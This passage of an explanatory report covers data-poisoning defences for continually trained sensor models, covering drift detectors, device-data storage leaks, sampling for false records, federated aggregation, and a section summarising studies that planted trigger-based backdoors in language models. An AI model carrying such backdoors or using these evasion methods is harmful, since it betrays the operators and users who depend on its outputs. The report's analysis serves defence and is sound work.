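Unbounded noise defeats the defender because the attacker can raise its variance as the number of tasks grows. Averaging T independent errors of equal variance divides that variance by T at most. The final estimate therefore has a variance of about 1 or more whether the noise has a variance of 100 over 100 tasks or 10,000 over 10,000 tasks, so collecting more data doesn't help. This attack is less of a concern for sensors, because a sensor has a fixed range and an operator can reject values outside it, whereas the shifted attack needs only the extra 0.10.

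### What the limit leaves open

Hu and Duan write in their abstract that "no defense succeeds" against these attacks, but they prove only that for some problems, no method of this kind can guarantee convergence. Their proof also assumes that the attacker poisons every task, and it does not cover attacks on only some of them. Shifting a tenth of the tasks would move an equally weighted average by a tenth of the shift, and a defender might recognise the altered tasks as a minority.

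An estimate that never converges to the true value can still be good enough in practice. If it is permanently wrong by 0.01, the pump's alarm might work just as well. Kloft and Laskov's limit on the attacker's progress is a weaker guarantee than convergence, because it caps the average error without removing it.

In other respects, the result is stronger than it looks. The theory allows for an attacker who knows the model and the current data, but the attacker in the proof only adds a constant. The true level also never changes in the proof, which makes the defender's job easier. A method that can't guarantee convergence in this simple case can't guarantee it for pumps that also wear out and get repaired.

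### Checking one update against the next

When attacks are rare, the defender can try to find the poisoned tasks and reject them. An unusually large update is a warning sign, but a genuine task can also cause one when it corrects the damage from a poisoned task. Suppose the pump's level is 0.40 and each task moves the estimate halfway to its reading. A poisoned reading of 0.80 moves the estimate from 0.40 to 0.60. The next genuine reading, 0.40, moves it back to 0.50.

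Hu and Duan's check combines two consecutive updates so that the effect of the model's earlier state cancels out. In the one-number case, their formula reduces to the difference between the two readings. The pair 0.80 and 0.40 therefore scores 0.40, while two genuine readings score about zero even if the estimate is still recovering from an attack. When the score is too high, the software discards both updates because the score doesn't identify which task was poisoned.

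For linear regression, there is a proven bound on the remaining error that is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. With ten poisoned tasks, the bound after 1,000 tasks is a tenth of the bound after 100. The proof covers an attacker who changes the labels but not the inputs.

It also assumes that the same true relation holds for every task, so it shows how to tell attacks from random error but not from a repair. A repair would trigger the check because the tasks before and after it differ. The software would discard two updates, then accept the new level once consecutive tasks agreed again. An attacker who shifted several consecutive tasks by the same amount could apparently get a false level accepted in the same way, although a limited number of such tasks would matter less and less as honest data accumulated.

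The check also has to keep 3p² + 2p numbers in memory for a model with p parameters, or about 3 million numbers when p is 1,000. An approximation makes the storage grow in proportion to p instead, which would suit small devices better.

### Limiting the effect of noise

If nearly every task contains bounded noise, rejecting the noisy ones would leave almost nothing to learn from. The noise eventually averages out, but an attacker can slow this by concentrating it on the combination of parameters that the data determine least precisely. Hu and Duan's other defence sets Hₜ to make the model more resistant to change where it is most exposed, until the attacker gains equally from targeting several combinations. In the special case they analyse, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T with or without this defence, but the defence reduces the part of the error caused by the attack.

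### What the experiments tested

Hu and Duan tested both defences on image collections that they divided into 100 tasks of 500 images each. For CIFAR-100, they used a large pretrained network to turn each image into 768 numbers and trained only a final linear layer. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

In the test of rare attacks, the attacker poisoned 10 of the 100 tasks. The software flagged a pair of tasks if its score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. This rule caught all the attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with the check stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Without the check, the model learned more slowly, but its accuracy showed no obvious sign of an attack.

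These attacks were large, however. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 numbers for every image in a poisoned task, a total squared change of 38.4 million per task. The budget in the experiment with frequent noise was 2,000. Catching such a large change is weak evidence of how well the check would catch a shift the size of an ordinary repair.

In the experiment with frequent noise, the attacker could alter every CIFAR-100 task. The model learned faster and lost less accuracy with the adjusted penalty than with standard EWC.

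The replay method iCaRL did better than plain EWC when attacks were rare, because its clean stored examples kept the model from drifting too far. It did much worse than the penalty methods when noise was frequent. Hu and Duan leave the theory of replay to future work.

### Drift detectors under attack

Operators often use a drift detector to decide when to adapt a model. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) explains that these detectors report that something changed but not what. Detectors that monitor a model's errors treat every alarm as a change in the relation between inputs and labels, even if only the inputs changed. Detectors that monitor the inputs miss a change that affects only that relation. Oda's detector identified the kind of change correctly in all 40 test runs, but it had no category for attacks. False readings can produce either kind of change, and they fooled the drift detector in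 the fan experiment.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) warned that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed model. An attacker's changes depend on that model, and the attacker can also manipulate the detector.

The number of alarms is a poor sign of poisoning. In *Online AutoML*, one learner set off no alarms on clean data and 15 when 40% of the training labels were wrong. Another set off 13 alarms in both cases.

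A detector can also miss a change entirely. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) studied detectors that compare the data in two time windows, which is a common design. If both windows slide along the stream and each is 100 readings long, the detector can't detect a pattern that repeats every 100 readings, because both windows always contain the same mix. Hinder and colleagues proved which changes each arrangement of windows misses, and tests on artificial streams matched the theory in all but one case. A detector with a fixed reference window of 100 readings missed one repeating pattern that a detector with a reference window of 150 readings caught. Running detectors with different windows therefore reduces the range of changes an attacker can make undetected.

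Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector to resist poisoning. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent examples and their labels, and it monitors its reconstruction error for a change in trend. To protect the network, they limit the influence of extreme examples on its training and switch off inputs that look like noise.

The researchers compared the new detector with five standard ones on 12 streams, including 2.3 million readings from a laboratory's sensors. In one test, they gave wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples. With the standard detectors, the classifier's accuracy often fell towards that of random guessing as the share of wrong labels grew. With the new detector, accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream, even at 25%.

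In the other test, they inserted up to 100 blocks of 250 artificial examples, each block forming a coherent false pattern. This did more harm. With the standard detectors, accuracy fell below random guessing, even though 100 blocks make up at most 2.5% of any stream. The journal version received a *Correction* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2024), so the preprint's figures need some caution.

The more basic limitation is that nobody designed the poison to defeat the new detector. Korycki and Krawczyk assume that real drift becomes increasingly common in the stream, while attacks are intermittent and affect only a small part of it. A patient attacker who controls a pump's only sensor can make false readings fit this description of real drift.

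In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested an attacker who tried to get past both a malware classifier and a drift detector. A human analyst examined the 500 files the detector ranked most unfamiliar, out of about 6,200 in one dataset. The attacker knew only a tenth of the original training data.

Larger changes to the malware raised the attack's success rate against the classifier alone from about 78% to 100%. When the classifier was combined with a detector called CADE, making a large change even larger could lower the success rate, because the files began to look unfamiliar. Adding more poisoned training examples sometimes lowered it too. Attacks succeeded much more often against a different detector that relied on the malware classifier's own internal signals.

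### Evidence from outside the stream

The analyst in that study added information the stream did not contain by judging what a file actually does. *METANOIA* notes that some earlier intrusion detectors also relied on human guidance when they retrained. For a machine, the outside evidence might be a maintenance record or a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control. The table shows how these could separate cases that produce similar readings on one vibration sensor.

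| What happened | First sensor | Independent second sensor | Maintenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repair changed the vibration | Changes | Changes to match | Shows a repair |
| The machine is wearing out | Changes slowly | Changes slowly to match | Shows nothing |
| An attacker falsified the first sensor | Changes | Stays the same | Shows nothing |
| An attacker falsified it during a repair | Changes | Changes by a different amount | Shows a repair |

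Neither Hu and Duan nor Korycki and Krawczyk tested this kind of evidence, but Hinder and colleagues give a small example of how much background knowledge can help. They monitored pressure in a water network to find leaks. Water demand follows daily and weekly cycles, so a detector that used one-day windows reported weekends as changes. With one-week windows, the weekly cycle no longer registered as a change, and the detector mainly reported the leak.

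A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't disturb it in the same way. One loudspeaker might shake two accelerometers at once. A temperature sensor would be harder to disturb with sound, but some repairs might not change its reading.

The rule for comparing the sensors also has to be kept out of retraining. Otherwise, each retraining can change the relation the detector expects between the sensors, which is how Kravchik and colleagues' attacks succeeded. An operator could instead fix the expected relation in advance and let only an engineer change it.

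A maintenance record can show that a change was due, but not that its size is right. An attacker who knows the schedule could wait for the next bearing replacement and add a false shift to the sensor's readings that day. A technician could catch this by measuring the vibration with a handheld instrument after the repair and comparing the result with the installed sensor's reading.

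## Why is a growing store of device data hard to secure and to check?

An operator who suspects an attack needs old readings to compare with the new ones, and has to be sure that nobody has changed the old ones since. Both get harder as the store grows. Suppose 10,000 devices each send 1 gigabyte (GB) a day. Together they send 10 terabytes (TB) a day, which comes to 3.65 petabytes (PB) a year. (A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes.)

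### How much data real fleets send

Most cars send far less than 1 GB a day. BMW's 24.5 million connected vehicles account for 184 TB a day, or about 7.5 megabytes (MB) per car, according to PYMNTS's *BMW’s AI Runs 16 Billion Daily Requests and 600 Use Cases*. In March 2024, a BMW manager told AWS, the Amazon business that hosts the system, that 22.3 million cars accounted for 145 TB a day. Since then, the traffic has grown by 27% and the fleet by only 10%. These totals include traffic for remote door locking and software updates, so only part of the data can be useful for training.

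The head of digital business at Tata Motors, an Indian manufacturer, told investors in June 2026 that the company held about 12 PB of data (Abidi and Thakkar, 2026, *Inside Tata Motors' Data Bet*). The data come from more than a million trucks and buses, and the company has been collecting them on its current platform since 2020.

Robots can produce far more data. *The Robot Data Factory* (Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues, 2026) estimates storage needs for a planned fleet of 120 research robots that would record around the clock. Each robot, with seven video streams, a laser scanner and a touch-sensitive hand, would produce an estimated 3.32 TB a day after compression.

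| Fleet | Devices | Total volume | Per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW, March 2024 | 22.3 million | 145 TB a day | 6.5 MB a day |
| BMW, 2026 | 24.5 million | 184 TB a day | 7.5 MB a day |
| Tata Motors, 2026 | Over 1 million | 12 PB since 2020 | About 12 GB in total |
| Worked example | 10,000 | 10 TB a day | 1 GB a day |
| Planned robot fleet | 120 | 398 TB a day | 3.32 TB a day |

Cars send so little partly because they use most of their data on board. In an older paper, Cisco, the network equipment maker, estimated that a commuter's car generates about 8 GB per day, rejecting a popular estimate of 4 TB. Cisco expected the car to transmit only a "valuable" subset.

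The number of records matters as well as their size, because somebody may have to check them. Samsara, which sells monitoring systems for vehicles and equipment, reported more than 25 trillion data points a year, or about 800,000 a second, in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). If the devices in the worked example send 1-kilobyte records, the operator receives 10 billion of them a day.

### Keys, permissions and copies

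Encrypting 10 TB a day is not difficult, because that averages only 116 MB a second, but managing the keys is harder. If all 10,000 devices share one key, somebody who extracts it from a single device can read every device's messages. Separate keys limit the exposure to one device's messages, but the operator then has to issue, renew and cancel 10,000 keys. Renewing each key once a year means about 27 renewals a day.

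An operator can encrypt each stored file with its own key and encrypt those keys with a master key. Replacing the master key then requires re-encrypting only the short file keys, not 3.65 PB of data. However, the training software has to read the data unencrypted, so anyone who takes over its account can read the data too.

Permissions should therefore be narrow. A gateway needs to add new files but not change old ones, and training software only needs to read files. These permissions become harder to keep separate as more teams use the data. At BMW, more than 12,000 developers work on a shared software platform, according to PYMNTS, though they may not all have access to vehicle data.

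BMW's *Data protection notice on the collection of video data* describes stricter rules for video. In April 2026, BMW began collecting short videos from the outside cameras of customers' cars, with the drivers' consent, to improve its driver-assistance systems. It encrypts the videos in the car, in transit and in storage, restricts access to a limited number of people, and monitors system access. It may also pass videos to development partners and other manufacturers.

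Each such transfer creates another copy, as do backups and the working files that engineers make for training. Three full copies of the worked example's first year would take up 10.95 PB. An attacker can steal the data from whichever copy is least protected. A false reading that the operator removes from the main store may also survive in a backup and return when somebody restores that backup.

### Deletion and investigation

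European data protection law gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and BMW tries to answer requests within a month. How much work erasing the data takes depends on how the operator arranged the files. If the operator stores each day's readings from all 10,000 devices in one file, removing one owner's data for a year means rewriting 365 files that hold 3.65 PB in total. With a separate file for each device and day, the operator only has to delete 365 files of 1 GB each, but has to keep track of 3.65 million files a year.

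Encrypting each device's data with a separate key makes the data easier to delete. When the operator destroys a device's key, that device's data become unreadable in every encrypted copy, including the backups. This fails if somebody kept the key or an unencrypted copy, and it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the data.

Privacy rules can also hinder an investigation. BMW deletes the vehicle identification number shortly after a video arrives, so that nobody can trace the video back to a particular car. The company warns that it may be unable to find a person's recordings without details such as the place and time. If BMW discovered that one car had been sending manipulated videos, it would also have to search for that car's other videos by place and time.

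If an operator stored each car's identifying number with its data, it could delete everything a compromised car had sent at once, but someone who stole the data could also use the number to track the car's owner. To reduce that risk, the operator could replace the number with a random code and store the link between the two in a separate system that only investigators can open.

### Checking that nothing has changed

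The usual way to check a file's integrity is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. The operator records the hash when the file arrives, then computes it again later and compares the two.

Checking stored files for changes means reading every file again. At 1 GB a second, checking 3.65 PB takes 42 days, during which another 420 TB arrive. The operator can split the work across many machines or check each file only when training needs it. With the second option, changes to unused files may go unnoticed for months.

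A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since it was first hashed, so the false vibration readings from the fan experiment would have passed this check. The check also fails if an attacker can replace both the file and its recorded hash, so the hashes belong in a system that the storage account cannot write to.

Legitimate changes also make stored data harder to check. Haddadin and colleagues plan to store the laser scanner's data in full at first, then re-encode them to a quarter of the size after each session. The new file will not match the old hash. If the re-encoding is exactly reversible, as they assume but have not yet shown, software can restore the original and check it against that hash. Otherwise, the operator has to trust the program that re-encoded the data.

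### What operators throw away

The Automotive Edge Computing Consortium (AECC), an industry group, estimates in *Driving Data to Deliver* that storing 100 PB at Amazon costs about US$2.1 million a month, or $21,000 per petabyte. The figure is several years old and covers only storage, but it is good enough for a comparison.

An operator who keeps everything from the 10,000 devices would pay about $77,000 a month at the end of the first year and $230,000 at the end of the third. One who deletes data after 90 days would never hold more than 0.9 PB and would pay about $19,000 a month. But by the end of an eight-month attack, like the slowest ones on the water-plant detectors, that operator would have deleted the readings from the first five months.

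Cost affects what data operators collect. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes planning the collection of driving data to minimise the combined cost of driving, storage, labelling and training, and mentions compressing camera and laser data to save space. An investigator might want data that operators following such a plan had no reason to collect or keep, such as an ordinary hour of driving before an odd event.

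Compression can be unavoidable. For the planned robots, Haddadin and colleagues call storing raw video "not viable", because one robot's seven streams would fill 3.4 PB a month. They plan to compress the video to about a 68th of its original size, and the original images may not be exactly recoverable. An investigator might then be unable to see the exact images the robot's model received. But later training also uses the compressed video, so an attacker who hides a faint trigger in the images must make sure it survives compression.

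In the same plan, numerical readings (joint positions, forces and touch signals) make up about 1% of the data before compression but 36% of the stored data, because the plan leaves them uncompressed. Anyone trying to save more space would probably reduce them next, but they are the readings an investigator would most need to work out whether a force sensor had reported false values.

BMW's cars permanently store video only when an event such as an emergency-braking warning triggers a recording, and each recording lasts at most 120 seconds. The cars continuously overwrite all other video. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but it leaves no video of ordinary driving to compare with a suspicious recording.

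### How the Volkswagen data leaked

In late 2024, the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, disclosed that anyone with some technical skill could have read data on about 800,000 electric cars from the Volkswagen group. An anonymous whistleblower had found the data, which Cariad, the group's software subsidiary, had stored with Amazon. Cariad had collected the data "to improve batteries and the associated software", according to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*.

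The slides for Flüpke and Kreil's *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht* ("We know where your car is parked") describe each step in reaching the data. A search for the company's web addresses and directories found one that returned a heap dump, a copy of everything in a running program's memory. A standard tool for finding text in such files turned up a user name and a secret for the program. Exchanging these for an access token gave access to the data.

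The exposed store contained 9.5 TB of status messages, less than the worked example's fleet would send in a day. The messages included about 893 million positions from 807,357 vehicles, accurate to about 10 centimetres for 468,721 of the vehicles and to about 10 kilometres for the rest. Other files held more than 15 million records on vehicles and more than 600,000 on users, with names and email addresses. By combining these records with the positions, the finders could tell where people lived and worked, and which cars regularly parked at the buildings of intelligence services.

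According to Flüpke and Kreil, the company forgot to switch off the address that gave out the heap dump, to shorten the coordinates, and to disable one of the compromised passwords. Battery research hardly requires a car's position to within 10 centimetres, so shorter coordinates would have made the leak less harmful without hindering the engineers much. Encryption by the storage service would have made little difference, because such a service decrypts the files for anyone who presents valid credentials.

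Cariad responded within hours of the club's warning and later closed the security gap, according to heise online. Cariad had found no sign that anyone else had accessed the data, but its analysis was not yet finished.

### Microsoft's overwritable store

Microsoft's exposure involved training material rather than device data, but it allowed a different kind of harm. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, from the security company Wiz, describes how Microsoft researchers published image-recognition models and told users to download them through a link to an Azure storage account. The link contained a token that was supposed to grant access only to those files, but it opened the whole account, including another 38 TB of private data. That data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

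The token also allowed visitors to overwrite and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the published models with altered ones, and the models' file format allows hidden code to run when somebody opens a file. Wiz raises this possibility but reports no sign that it happened.

The researchers first published the token in July 2020. When it expired in October 2021, they extended it to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later. For nearly three years, the account would have looked private to an administrator. Users create this kind of token on their own computers, and Azure does not record its creation. Cancelling one token means replacing the account's key, which also disables every other token signed with that key.

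It is just as hard to find out afterwards who used such a token. The operator must already have turned on detailed logging for each storage account. Logging is charged by the number of requests, so it would be especially expensive for a busy store of device data. By default, Azure keeps summary records of account activity for up to 93 days, which covers only a small part of an exposure that lasted almost three years.

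### Theft and alteration

Theft and alteration require different defences. In the Volkswagen case, Flüpke and Kreil describe reading the data, which doesn't change the files or any model trained on them. Hashes therefore cannot reveal such theft, and only access logs might. Deleting the stolen data from the store afterwards doesn't remove the thief's copy.

An attacker who alters stored data may damage the model without harming the people in the data. If the attacker changes readings before the next retraining, the model learns from the altered readings even though every sensor worked properly and every message arrived intact. Hashes can reveal the change, and older versions of the files let the operator undo it, provided the attacker couldn't delete those versions too.

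Stolen data can also help an attacker poison later training data. The attackers in the water-plant and fan experiments needed to know the machines' signals in advance, and a thief can learn them from a year of stolen readings. The thief can also train a copy of the model and practise attacks on it, as Su and colleagues' attacker did. An operator who discovers a theft therefore has a reason to distrust data that arrive later, even if nobody has altered the stored data.

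### Looking for a few false records

Suppose the operator wants to know whether a store contains poisoned records and draws some at random for inspection. If a share p of the records is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n records contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the sample has to contain

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

records, which is roughly 3/p when p is small. If 1% of the records are poisoned, 299 are enough. If 250 in a billion are poisoned, it takes about 12 million. Somebody who spends ten seconds on each record would finish the first sample in 50 minutes and the second in about 17 working years.

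Even a modest collection is too large for people to inspect. BMW's service for analysing pictures and sounds receives 1.3 million files a day, according to AWS's *The BMW Group manages 1.3 PB of vision and sound analytics data*. A person who opened one file a second without a break would need 15 days to get through one day's files.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every poisoned record they examine, but well-made poisoned records look normal. If the inspector spots only one in ten of the poisoned records they examine, the sample needed to detect a 1% share of poisoned records rises from 299 to 2,995.

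Software can examine all billion records, but false alarms are a problem. A check that wrongly flags one normal record in a thousand would raise about a million false alarms and catch at most 250 poisoned records. People would have to review about 4,000 flagged records for each poisoned one.

The operator can improve on random sampling by using what they know about where records came from. False records are rarely spread evenly across a fleet. If they all come from one device in a fleet of 10,000, and that device sends nothing else, a random sample needs about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of including a false one. Checking one record from each device requires only 10,000 records and is certain to include a false one. An attacker can counter this by mixing a few false records with many honest ones, and the operator then has to compare each device's behaviour over a longer period. Both methods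 work only if the store still shows which device sent each record.

### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

As a store grows, a fixed amount of poisoned data becomes a smaller share of it, which reduces the effect on a running average. In the one-number model from earlier, cutting the attacker's share of the readings from 10% to 1% cuts the shift from about 0.11 to about 0.01. This dilution may not protect other kinds of models.

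Extra honest data may do little to weaken a backdoor, because a backdoor ties a behaviour to a trigger that honest data don't contain. In the largest test so far, researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The amount of text grew with the size of the model, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest were under the standard recipe.

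The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

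The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked about equally well across sizes, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion, a share more than 20 times smaller.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern without changing the model's size, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because larger models learn more from each example and so offset the dilution. They fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

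Two of their smaller experiments are relevant to a data stream. In one, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each training batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of update steps on poisoned data. If so, an attacker would need less poison by spreading it over many batches than by sending it all at once. In the other experiment, further training on clean data alone gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

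### Later tests, and what they mean for sensors

*SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors in language models that operate other software. In 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even where 750 would have been almost half of the data, and backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much narrower test of dilution. The study also shows that other behaviours and training methods can require more than 250 poisoned examples.

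In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to poisoned training data strengthened a backdoor. The backdoor was meant to make a model answer in German when the prompt began with the user name Michael. With a fixed set of poisoned examples, the small model Gemma-3-4b-it never answered in German after training on them alone, but did so 98.7% of the time after training that also included the largest amount of clean data. When the dataset size was fixed instead, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the examples poisoned, and disappeared when all of them were. The extra training steps did not explain the increase. An operator who tests suspicious data on its own could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

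None of this shows that 250 false readings would be enough to poison a sensor model. The question matters because one device in the worked example, at 1 kilobyte per record, sends 250 records in about 22 seconds. But there are good reasons to expect a different result for sensor models. A detector small enough to fit on a microcontroller may have too few parameters to store a rare exception alongside its main task. A phrase can be an exact trigger that hardly ever occurs by chance, but sensor readings are noisy, and some genuine vibrations might resemble the trigger and weaken it. A model that keeps learning from a stream also forgets earlier data, while the language models in the main experiment were trained on poisoned data throughout.

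The sensor experiments described earlier do little to settle this. Ozbek and colleagues, for instance, added different amounts of contamination to the same normal data. A better test would hold the number of false readings fixed and add ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much clean data. Until somebody runs that test on vibration or pressure readings, an operator can rely on clean data to dilute attacks that shift an average, but probably shouldn't rely on it to dilute backdoors.

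### Attacks on the selection rule

Poisoned data's share of the store may matter less than its share of the data the operator selects for training. Operators of large fleets have to be selective. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that their robots would record far more data in a month than the models they consider could efficiently learn from, and they expect the main task to become picking the most informative part. Software usually selects unusual events or examples for which the current model's predictions are uncertain.

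Suppose a fleet records a million video clips and the software selects 1,000 for training. An attacker supplies 100 of the million, or 0.01%. Random selection would most likely pick none of them. But if the attacker makes all 100 look interesting enough for the software to select, they displace 100 genuine clips and become 10% of the training data. In the running-average model, that would raise the limit on the attacker's progress from 0.0001 to 0.11.

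Research on active learning has studied this problem for years. In active learning, the model selects unlabelled examples for a person to label, often those for which its predictions are least certain. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), this "plays right into the adversary's hands", because an attacker can design examples close to the boundary between two classes, where predictions are least certain.

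In an early experiment on artificial data, reported in *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a model that picked only the examples it was most uncertain about chose the attacker's in every round, and the boundary it learned tilted away from the correct one. A selection rule with criteria almost opposite to those the attack was designed for was hardly affected, but it picked too many examples from one class. In this experiment, the attack mostly delayed good learning instead of preventing it.

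Later attacks did more damage. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021) tested an attack on active learning combined with a network already trained to process images or sounds. The attacker had a 94.8% success rate in controlling which examples the model selected for labeling, even when clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones 50 to 1. Of these tests, the ones on sound are the closest to vibration monitoring.

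*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) planted backdoors through the rule that selects training examples. The clean-label attack starts with examples for which the model's predictions are uncertain, poisons them, then adjusts them to increase that uncertainty. The backdoor worked on up to 94% of triggered inputs, a 43% improvement over the same kind of attack under random selection.

A vehicle's recording trigger could be vulnerable to a similar attack, though none of these studies tested such a trigger. BMW says that obstacles on the road and emergency-braking warnings start a recording. Someone who repeatedly staged such an event could get many recordings into the collection without altering a car's software. BMW uses each recording's position to avoid collecting the same place many times, which should limit how much one staged scene can contribute. An attacker could respond by moving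 to other places or falsifying the position signal.

A limit on how many examples each device can contribute would also help. If the software accepts at most 10 clips from any one car, an attacker with one car can supply no more than 1% of a training set of 1,000 clips. The operator has to apply that limit before deleting the car's identity.

Operators can also keep a random sample of the raw data, regardless of what their selection rules pick. In the worked example, a 1% sample would add 36.5 TB a year, and by the end of the first year storing it would cost about $770 a month. The sample would show what ordinary readings looked like at the time, and comparing it with the selected data could reveal that one place, device or kind of event had become suspiciously common. The choice of readings has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows which ones the operator will keep can behave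 normally when those readings are taken.

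## Does leaving the data on the devices help?

Federated learning removes the central store of raw readings, which makes theft less damaging but poisoning harder to detect. Each device trains the model on its own readings and sends the operator only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, called updates. An attacker can still falsify the readings, and one who takes over a device can also falsify the update.

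### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, which Alhawas and Rassam (2026), in *Federated Learning in Edge Computing*, describe as a repeating cycle:

1. The server sends the current model to some or all of the devices.
2. Each device trains the model on its own readings.
3. Each device sends back an update, usually the difference between its new parameters and the old ones.
4. The server combines the updates, normally by averaging them, and applies the result to the shared model.

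Suppose ten devices train a model with one parameter. Nine send an update of 1, and the tenth, which an attacker controls, sends −20. The mean is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction from the other nine updates. The attacker could make the mean −5 by sending −59. The median is 1 in both cases.

Some federated systems have thousands to billions of devices, and the server picks a small share of them for each round. Others connect at most about a hundred organisations, such as airlines or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

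### What the operator gains and loses

If the model for the earlier fleet of 10,000 devices has a million parameters of 4 bytes each, an update is 4 MB. With one update per device per day, the server receives 40 GB a day instead of 10 TB, which also cuts the cost of central storage. The server can delete the updates after combining them, so a leak like Volkswagen's would not expose an archive of car positions. But Alhawas and Rassam note that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates.

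But leaving the data on the devices means the operator can no longer inspect the examples. With the raw data, an engineer who doubts a vibration reading can look at its spectrum or compare it with another sensor's. Pang and colleagues point out that a human monitor can't interpret a model update, which is a long list of numbers. If somebody had played sound from the loudspeaker at a fan in a federated system, the server would have received an update from a device that had apparently learned a new operating mode. By the time anyone asked for the readings behind the update, the device might have overwritten them.

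### Poisoned readings, forged updates and fake devices

An attacker who only poisons the local data has limited influence, because the device's own software still computes the update. Suppose the model's estimate of a valve's vibration is 0.50 and the sensor can't report more than 1.00. However long the device trains on false readings of 1.00, its estimate should not rise above 1.00, so the update is at most 0.50. An attacker who has taken over the software can instead send an update of 1,000. This attack, called model poisoning, requires breaking into the device, but that access also lets the attacker read the model's parameters whenever the server selects the device. The accumulative attack depended on reading those parameters.

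The attacker can also create fake devices, which are programs that pose as real ones. According to *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the success of data poisoning rises in proportion to the number of devices the attacker controls, so poisoning a large system takes a lot of resources. Using fake devices takes far fewer resources than using real ones.

In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compared the costs. They assumed that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked camera or router for $1 and that one in a hundred of these devices runs the target application and holds real data, so a compromised device with real data costs $100. In a mixed attack, the attacker uses the data from a few compromised devices to generate realistic data for many fake ones. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 photographs when the attacker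 controlled 20% of all devices and the server used the median.

| Attacker's devices | Assumed cost | Model's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.49% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61% |

Guessing would achieve 10%, so one device with real data was nearly as useful to the attacker as 200. The prices are illustrative, and the attack works only if the operator lets unknown devices join. A factory can keep a list of its own 200 sensors, but an app that anyone can install is much more exposed.

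### Combining the updates more carefully

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule whose result a few false updates can't change much. The table shows the results of the main rules for the ten updates from the first example.

| Rule | What the server does | Result | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all updates | −1.1 | Every device is honest |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 1 | Most devices are honest and roughly agree |
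| Trimmed mean | Drops the m highest and m lowest values of each parameter, then averages the rest | 1, with m = 1 | There are at most m attackers |
| Krum | Picks the one update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 1 | The operator knows the largest possible number of attackers, and honest updates lie close together |
| Clipping | Shrinks every update that exceeds a size limit, then averages | 0.7, with a limit of 2 | Harmful updates are large |
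| FLTrust | Gives more weight to updates that resemble one the server computes from its own trusted data | 1, if the server's own update is 1 | The trusted data resemble the devices' data |

Most of these rules rely on honest devices sending similar updates, but real devices often don't. Pumps differ in age, load and surroundings, so their honest updates might range from −2 to 4 with an average of 1. An attacker who sends −2 in every round looks like an unusual but honest pump, and still pulls the mean of ten devices from 1 to 0.7. Heyi Zhang and colleagues, who built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences for federated learning, describe an even less conspicuous attack. The attacker copies one honest device's update, giving that device's peculiarities extra weight. The copy is hard to filter out because its contents are genuine.

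The same differences can make a robust rule discard honest data. If seven pumps send 1 and three pumps of a newer design send 5, the mean is 2.2 but the median is 1, so a model updated with the median learns nothing from the newer pumps.

### A test on aircraft engines

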